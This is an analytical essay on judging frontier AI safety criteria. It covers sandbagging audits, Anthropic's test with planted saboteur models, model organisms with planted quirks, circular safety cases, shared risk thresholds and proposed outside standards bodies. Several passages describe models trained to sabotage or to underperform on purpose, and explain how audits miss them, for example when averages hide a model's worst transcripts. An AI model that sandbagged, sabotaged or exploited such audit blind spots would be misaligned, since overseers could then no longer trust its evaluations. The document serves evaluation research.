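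With 160 hours of work, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so the pass rate was 0 for safe systems and 0.5 for unsafe ones. The audit's discriminating power, the first rate minus the second, was −0.5, which is worse than tossing a coin. When the team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

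Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why it did badly at first.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that Anthropic ran on its own release procedure. The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman had two hours to judge the models, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits, and got all five right.

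The automated part alone found only one saboteur. The other two had average scores no worse than the benign models' because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid their worst acts. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An evaluation that reported only averages would have passed two models that had written down their intention to sabotage the company.

Catching all three saboteurs is good evidence that Anthropic's audit is not trivial, but three is a small sample. An audit that caught any given saboteur only 37% of the time would still catch all three about once in twenty tries. These models had also not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues expect that sabotage disguised as honest mistakes would be much harder to find.

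### What an audit proves when it finds nothing

If one known-bad system fails a criterion, the criterion is not trivial. If ten known-bad systems pass, evaluators have more reason to suspect that nothing can fail it, but they cannot prove this because an eleventh might fail.

An audit that finds nothing is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a problem if there were one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 13% of hidden aims, as Anthropic's single agent did, a clean report lowers the chance to 9%. If they catch 42%, it lowers the chance to 6%. They would need to catch about 91% to lower it to 1%.

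These figures assume that auditors find real faults as often as planted ones, but researchers disagree about whether real faults are harder or easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues think the faults in the AuditBench models may be too easy to find, because narrow training leaves traces that a naturally arising fault might not. Taylor and colleagues point out that the faults in their own models may be too hard to find, because the red team trained the models directly to underperform. If a model had to work out for itself when to underperform, its written reasoning might reveal that it was doing so.

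In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied "model organisms", their term for models with a deliberately planted behaviour, to test how much the planting method matters. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They tried to make the models with each quirk show it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still varied greatly in how well they found the quirk. The tools often did worst when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise.

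Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers should test known-bad models before using them to test anything else. They propose checking that a model shows the fault when it should, keeps its general abilities, and writes and processes text much as it did before. Among 19 models from the Lottery suite, quirks were easier to read with one common tool in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Poorly made models can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, and unrealistic training can make it look better.

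### Safety cases that go in a circle

Developers increasingly combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. A safety case can contain sound tests and still fail to show that the system is safe if its conclusion is one of its premises.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell et al., 2006), based partly on real safety cases, distinguishes a circular argument, which uses its claim as a premise, from an argument by circular definition, which defines a key term in a way that makes the claim trivially true. For example, "The model is safe because it stayed below our danger threshold" is an argument by circular definition if the developer defines the threshold as whatever level its released models have reached.

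Circles in AI safety cases can be long enough to escape notice. Consider this one:

- The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, because it did badly on the tests.
- The test scores are reliable, because the model does not underperform on purpose.
- It does not underperform on purpose, because it lacks the ability to plan such a thing.
- It lacks that ability, because it did badly on tests of planning.

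Each step of the argument looks reasonable alone, but a model hiding its abilities would produce the same scores and support the same argument. The argument stops being circular if one step rests on independent evidence, for example if evaluators train the model on correct answers and its scores do not rise.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The last kind is circular if the main evidence for the advisers' credibility is a favourable assessment by the model under review or by closely related models.

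Anthropic creates this kind of risk by using Claude to build and assess later versions of Claude. Its case that current models are unlikely to sabotage the company relies partly on audits that found no sabotage, and Claude models help run those audits. The experiment with planted saboteurs provided evidence that didn't rely on Claude assessing Claude, because the researchers knew which models were saboteurs without having to trust the audit. Bowman's reading of the transcripts also provided such evidence.

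Reviewers can look for circular reasoning by diagramming the argument, with an arrow from each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. If the arrows lead from a claim back to itself, reviewers should remove that claim as a premise and see what support remains. The diagram won't reveal circular definitions, so reviewers also have to replace each key term with its definition and reread the argument.

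### The checks applied to four clauses

The table applies the five checks to simplified versions of four clauses from earlier examples. The clause about rivals comes from Meta's framework, under which a model is below the critical threshold if the catastrophe could happen without it.

| Check | Effort: the model refuses what it recognises as harmful | Rivals: the catastrophe could happen without this model | Self-written rules: the developer follows its own framework | Self-judged readiness: the developer's assessment clears the model |
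|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would fail? | A model that knowingly helps with harm | The only model that makes an attack possible | A developer that breaks a published promise | A model that its own developer finds too dangerous |
| Do known-bad systems fail? | Not if they recognise no harm | Not if two are equally dangerous | Not if a reckless developer promised little | Three overt saboteurs did at Anthropic, which did not include concealed ones |
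| What if another standard applies? | A weak model fails by a better model's recognition | Both dangerous models fail if assessors consider each alone | A developer may fail by a competitor's framework | Outside assessors may reach a different verdict |
| Can getting worse help? | Yes, by recognising less | Yes, if rivals' models become more dangerous | Yes, by promising less | Yes, if the model becomes better at hiding faults |
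| Who can move the standard afterwards? | The developer, by retraining the model | Rivals, and the developer when it assesses them | The developer, if it publishes the change | The developer's leaders, when they weigh the evidence |

Something could fail each of these clauses, so an auditor who stopped after the first row would clear all four. The readiness clause does best, mainly because one developer, Anthropic, has tested its audit on models it knew to be bad. That result covers the audit but not the executives who decide what to do about its findings.

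A criterion can pass all five checks and still measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues examined 80 released models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models, reducing their chat quality to 86% of the original model's, and a judge could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. A fluency test with a fixed pass mark might therefore separate these models from undamaged ones very well. It would also pass the checks, because clumsy models would fail it, every model would face the same mark, becoming less fluent would never help, and an outside body could set the mark in advance. But a fluent model with the same hidden rule would pass the test, because it measures only fluency.

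## Repairs and what they cost

If a criterion depends on the system or its developer, an auditor can usually repair it by taking one decision away from them. The right repair depends on which decision caused the fault. For example, keeping the test questions secret doesn't help if the developer can rewrite the limit, and fixing the limit doesn't help if the developer decides which models it covers.

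| What depends on the system or its developer | Repair | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline moves with each release | Fix it at a date | It grows out of date |
| Only the increase in risk counts | Add a limit on total risk | Somebody has to estimate the total |
| A small increase distracts from a large total | Publish both figures | Publication alone fails no model |
| The developer picks the limit after seeing results | Commit to tests and limits beforehand | Testers can make less use of what they learn |
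| The model's own recognition decides which cases count | Have independent reviewers classify the cases | Reviewers cost money and make mistakes too |
| Researchers fit an interpretation to the model | Try it on new inputs and on untrained models | A true but narrow interpretation may fail |
| The system changes the people who rate it | Add an examiner whom it cannot influence | The examiner may overrule people who sincerely changed their minds |
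| One company writes, applies and revises the rule | Give the three jobs to different bodies | Decisions take longer, and more people learn the company's secrets |

### Dates and totals

A baseline fixed to a date cannot drift, but it can stop being useful. OpenAI compared the biological help its models give with that of tools available in 2021. As models improve, all of them will exceed that baseline, and the threshold will then fail to distinguish between them, just as it would if no model crossed it.

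Statistical offices have a similar problem when they update the basket of goods behind a price index. They can price the old and new baskets over the same period to show how much of a change in the index comes from the new basket. A developer could likewise judge one model by both the old and new baselines before retiring the old baseline, as Google could have done with Gemini 3 Pro.

A limit on total risk prevents the gradual increase that a relative test permits. With a limit of 25 as well as the ten-point allowance, Ash would still have passed and Birch would have failed. But that example specified the point at which harm begins, and the record of rare catastrophes is too short to establish such a point. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none for 300 years, so a few decades without a disaster cannot show that the risk is below 1%.

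Analysts therefore split a catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply the estimates. The errors multiply too, so if each of five estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be off by a factor of 32.

Publishing the increase and the total together takes much less work, because rough figures are enough to correct the worst misreadings. For example, a model that raises a 10% risk by a tenth adds a full percentage point. That is 10,000 times as much as a model adds by doubling a one-in-a-million risk, even though doubling sounds more alarming.

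### Deciding before the results

Medical researchers have long experience of committing to a test in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 on large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit from the treatment. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials and say beforehand what they would measure, only two did. Other practices changed over the same years, but such a drop would be expected if researchers had previously chosen the measure that made a treatment look good.

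AI evaluators cannot commit to everything in advance, because they learn about a model while testing it. When Astra got a perfect score on a public hacking test, OpenAI rightly built a new test from more recent flaws. A one-way rule would allow this. After seeing results, evaluators may add a test that the model could fail, but they may not remove a test or loosen a limit.

The rule makes safe models more likely to fail. If each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a safe model that has to pass five tests will fail at least one 23% of the time. Evaluators can reduce these wrongful failures by agreeing beforehand how they will recheck a failure, as long as they recheck some passes in the same way. In its staff survey, Anthropic followed up only the worried answers and did not recheck the others.

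### One clause rewritten

Consider this promise: "We will deploy a model when we judge our safeguards sufficient." A developer could break it only by releasing a model that it considered inadequately protected. Here is a version for one danger that a model can fail:

> We will deploy a model only if an assessor whom we neither choose nor pay has tried 1,000 times to get prohibited help with biological weapons from it and has succeeded no more than four times. The assessor must publish its protocol before training ends, and a copy of the model with weakened safeguards must have failed under the same protocol. If the result is missing or disputed, we will not deploy. Any looser version of this clause will apply only to models whose training begins after we publish that version.

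| Change | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A count replaces "sufficient" | Two people can agree on whether a model passed |
| The assessor publishes the protocol early | Nobody can choose easy attempts after seeing the model |
| An outsider does the counting | The company cannot classify a partial answer as a refusal |
| A weakened copy has to fail | The protocol has shown that it can detect the fault |
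| No result means no deployment | The company gains nothing by delaying or obstructing the test |
| Looser versions apply only to later models | The company cannot relax the rule to suit a finished model |

The limit of four in 1,000 is based on calculated pass rates. A model that gave prohibited help in 1% of attempts would pass about 3% of the time, and one that gave it in 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. The test therefore separates those two models well, provided the attempts resemble those of real attackers.

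Somebody still has to defend treating 1% as too dangerous, which leads back to the difficulty of estimating total risk. Attackers will also invent methods that the protocol doesn't include, so the assessor would have to repeat the test after release. The words "or disputed" would let one obstinate assessor block a release indefinitely, so the clause would need a deadline and a person to settle disputes. The test also covers only biological weapons, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in some other way.

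### Common thresholds for every company

A developer that adopted this clause alone would bear costs that its rivals avoided. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) look for minimum thresholds that all companies could share and a common way to measure them. Any company could still set a stricter limit. The paper compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on cybersecurity, biology and automated AI research, and reaches a different result for each.

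Two releases in April 2026 illustrate why a shared cybersecurity threshold would matter. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" and added the safeguards that its framework required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic restricted access to the model, though its policy did not require this.

The attack has 32 steps and takes place on a simulated corporate network. Under the proposed minimum, a developer must strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the whole attack at least some of the time. Evaluators would fix in advance the number of trials, the supporting software and a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Success rates keep rising as models get more computing power, so without a fixed budget a developer could get a low score by giving its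 model too little. No model before 2026 had finished the attack. GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

Anterola and colleagues do not want the verdict to depend on a single lucky run, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the interval they chose, the lower end is above zero if and only if the model succeeds at least once. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The requirement is therefore equivalent to "at least one success", which is the rule they were trying to avoid. Engineers would call this inherent vacuity, and a vacuity check would find it. Requiring a lower end above 1% would fix it, since two successes in ten would still pass, with a lower end of 2.5%, but one would not.

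The number of trials also affects the verdict. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 trials and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues are right to fix the number of trials beforehand.

They also estimated the danger in dollars. Assuming that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, they calculated that giving the public ordinary access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion. To keep the increase below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of that level. But the starting figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, many of the other inputs are their own assumptions, and the calculation leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. They sensibly based the threshold on the simulated attack rather than the dollar figures.

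For biology, they concluded that nobody can yet set a defensible minimum. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that every term in the calculation is a judgment about events that have not happened, whereas cybercrime analysts can check their estimates against thousands of real attacks. Existing tests also concentrate on planning and design, where models already score highly, while the main obstacles for an attacker are obtaining, preparing and spreading materials. Setting a minimum would require expert estimates of how much AI helps at those stages, and researchers have not yet produced them in a form that companies could share.

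The threshold for automated research is the most precise. A developer crosses it when AI progress runs at five times its earlier trend for at least three months:

(Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) ÷ (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ) ≥ 5r₀, with tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ at least three months.

C is a model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, t is its release date, k is how many models back the comparison goes, and r₀ is the trend over a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2024. Anterola and colleagues explain why the period must be fixed. If the rate of progress doubled every year, it would reach eight times the original trend in the third year and cross the threshold. If the baseline were the previous year's rate instead, progress would only ever be twice as fast as the baseline, and no model would cross the threshold.

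Mythos Preview scored 161, about four months after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the trend of 16.4, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

A company could avoid this threshold by delaying a release. A gain of 24 points in three months is 5.9 times the trend, but two more months' delay would reduce that to 3.5 times. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that outside auditors may need to see models before release.

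A deeper weakness is that the figure of five comes from the least demanding reading of thresholds that the three companies had already published. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's refers to a doubled rate, which over a year yields one extra year of progress. Five times the normal rate for three months yields the same extra year, since 4 × ¼ = 1, so the proposal treats the two as equivalent. This makes the proposal easy for the companies to accept, but, as with the tugs without radios, the number comes from the industry itself, and nothing shows that it is safe.

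No one could enforce a shared minimum at present either. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks but not for failing to meet a shared minimum.

### Who would run the outside body

Their comparison includes a good example of one company writing, applying and revising a rule. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading of its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons, "many models already" gave significant help. It decided that the literal reading didn't capture the danger it cared about, judged its new model to be below the threshold, and said it would probably change the wording. Version 3.4 of the policy is more precisely worded. Anthropic may well have been right each time, but nobody outside the company had to agree at any stage.

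Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants an outside body to take over some of these jobs. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Developers of the most advanced models would at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

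Hassabis expects the body to consult the companies when it develops its first tests, and later to write secret tests of its own. Until then, the companies would help set the tests for their own models. The body would also use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier" and therefore need testing. If it raised the bar as the best models improved, a model that needed testing one year could be exempt the next without becoming any safer.

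OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (Digital Journal, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had not decided what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

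Without federal oversight, the model loses an important part. Brokers fund FINRA too, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. Without an equivalent, the companies would judge themselves collectively instead of one by one.

Staffing could reduce that problem or make it worse. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the people under discussion for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but Christiano also has a formal tie to one of the companies the authority would judge. Some of those under discussion had not yet been approached. The working group disagreed about whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the government's testing centre. Critics feared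 that the founders could use the standards to keep out competitors, especially open-source developers.

Governments are considering stronger arrangements. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, identify three serious proposals in the US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a state could still act if the federal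 regulator became too lenient.

These proposals would take the final decision away from the developers. A federal regulator would still have to recruit experts, many of whom work for the companies or might hope to, and political leaders could press it to approve a favoured company's model.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This leaves the developers with more influence, because an auditor hired by a developer depends on that developer for its next contract.

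Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much such arrangements matter in an experiment published in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the factories in the study, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. So the industry's money could pay for honest audits once the industry no longer chose who received it. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much payment alone contributed.

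### The case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, thinks that some of these repairs can do harm. He argues that when Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, nobody knew what models would be able to do three years later or which safeguards would work. In his view, a firm commitment is valuable if its author has guessed the future correctly. Otherwise it can force a company to take expensive measures that do little for safety, and staff may then satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

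Karnofsky worried most about how the old policy affected Anthropic's judgment. The policy implied that, above certain thresholds, the company would need to protect its models against theft by governments. He saw no way to do that within a couple of years except by pausing or something close to it. Finding that a model had crossed such a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he thought it would have done the public little good, since competitors would have carried on. For this reason, he had felt pressure to find that models were below the thresholds.

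This pressure was more dangerous because the evidence was seldom conclusive, and a company can defend almost any finding when the evidence is that unclear. Nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse, it still could not show whether the risk was high or low.

Karnofsky still supports some targets. He says the policy succeeded most clearly in making models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which was a difficult but achievable goal. He compares it to a runner who does better by trying to beat a personal record than a world record. Version 3.0 accordingly separates what Anthropic plans to do, what it thinks the whole industry should do, and how much risk it believes its models pose. He expects Anthropic to report risks more honestly because a bad finding no longer triggers a self-imposed penalty.

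Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that others had made career decisions because of it. They argued that if the company had always meant to pause only when its competitors did, it could have written that. They also argued that a commitment leaders can revise whenever they disagree with it was never a commitment to pause. Karnofsky answered that his own writing had always allowed for exceptions and had aimed at regulation, not a voluntary pause. He added that the revision had taken about a year of hard work, so the company could hardly change the policy at will.

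Others objected that Karnofsky treated the lack of political support for a pause as a fixed fact, when Anthropic could help change it by publicly calling for a pause. Some thought the discussion paid too little attention to how much money the company and its staff stood to make. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies.

His account of the pressure is persuasive, partly because it is awkward for an insider to admit. But it supports more than one remedy. The pressure arose because the company that a finding would penalise also decided whether to make that finding. Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing the penalty. Letting an outsider decide would also relieve it, while keeping the penalty. No suitable outsider had the necessary access or authority in February 2026. That is a fair defence of what Anthropic did then, but a weaker defence of leaving the arrangement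 in place.

Karnofsky's objection to impossible targets is harder to answer by changing the judge. An independent assessor could honestly report that a model had crossed a threshold, and the company would still have no safeguard to install. It would then have to stop, perhaps for years, and no test can settle whether one company should do so alone, because that is a question about competition. The rewritten clause avoids this problem because it concerns the kind of protection Karnofsky considers achievable.

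### Who judges the judges

Moving a decision to an outsider raises the question of how anyone knows the outsider is right. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of about the second century AD, described the general problem. To settle a dispute about the criterion of truth, people need a criterion they already accept, but they can't have one until they settle the dispute. They can justify each criterion by another without end, argue in a circle, or stop at an assumption.

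The philosopher Roderick Chisholm restated this problem of the criterion in 1973 as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know something? Answering either seems to require answering the other first. Sceptics conclude that we can answer neither. Methodists, as Chisholm called them, begin with a rule, such as "knowledge comes from the senses", and accept whatever follows from it. Particularists begin with cases. They are surer that they have hands than of any theory of knowledge, so they reject a theory that implies otherwise. Chisholm was a particularist. He admitted that his answer begs the question, but thought every other answer did too. Another approach, associated with Nelson Goodman, is to begin with both rules and cases and use each to correct the other.

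Testing a criterion on known-bad systems is a particularist method, meaning that it starts from judgments about particular cases and uses them to check the general rule. Researchers are more certain that a model they trained to commit sabotage is unsafe than they are of any general definition of safety, so if an audit passes that model, they blame the audit. A law with a numerical threshold is closer to methodism, which judges cases by a general rule. Such a law goes wrong if nobody revises the threshold when it gives an absurd result.

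None of these answers supplies an ultimate judge, but people can often measure how good their judges are without one. Suppose three assessors each classify the same large set of models as safe or dangerous, and nobody knows the right answers. The first and second agree on 74% of the models, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Let a, b and c stand for how far each assessor is above chance, so that a is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for someone who is always right. If the assessors' mistakes are independent, the first two will agree on a share (1 + ab) ÷ 2 of the models, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. This gives

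ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32 and bc = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.64, so a is 0.8 and the first assessor is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. The calculation needs no answer key, but it assumes that all three assessors do better than chance and that each is as likely to misjudge a safe model as a dangerous one.

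The calculation works only if the assessors' mistakes are independent. If the three assessors were copies of one judge model, they would agree every time, and the calculation would rate them all as perfect even if they were wrong about half the models. Judges from different companies can also share blind spots, so the calculation will overestimate their accuracy too, though by less.

Shared interests can have the same effect as shared training. Three auditing firms that compete for one developer's business may all lean towards approval, which would make their agreement weak evidence of safety. Agreement is stronger evidence when the judges' interests push them towards opposite errors. A developer gains by underrating the danger of its model, while an insurer that would have to pay for any damage gains by overrating it. If both have good access to the model and conclude that it is safe, their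 agreement counts as evidence even if neither is impartial, although both could still miss a fault that nobody has thought to look for.
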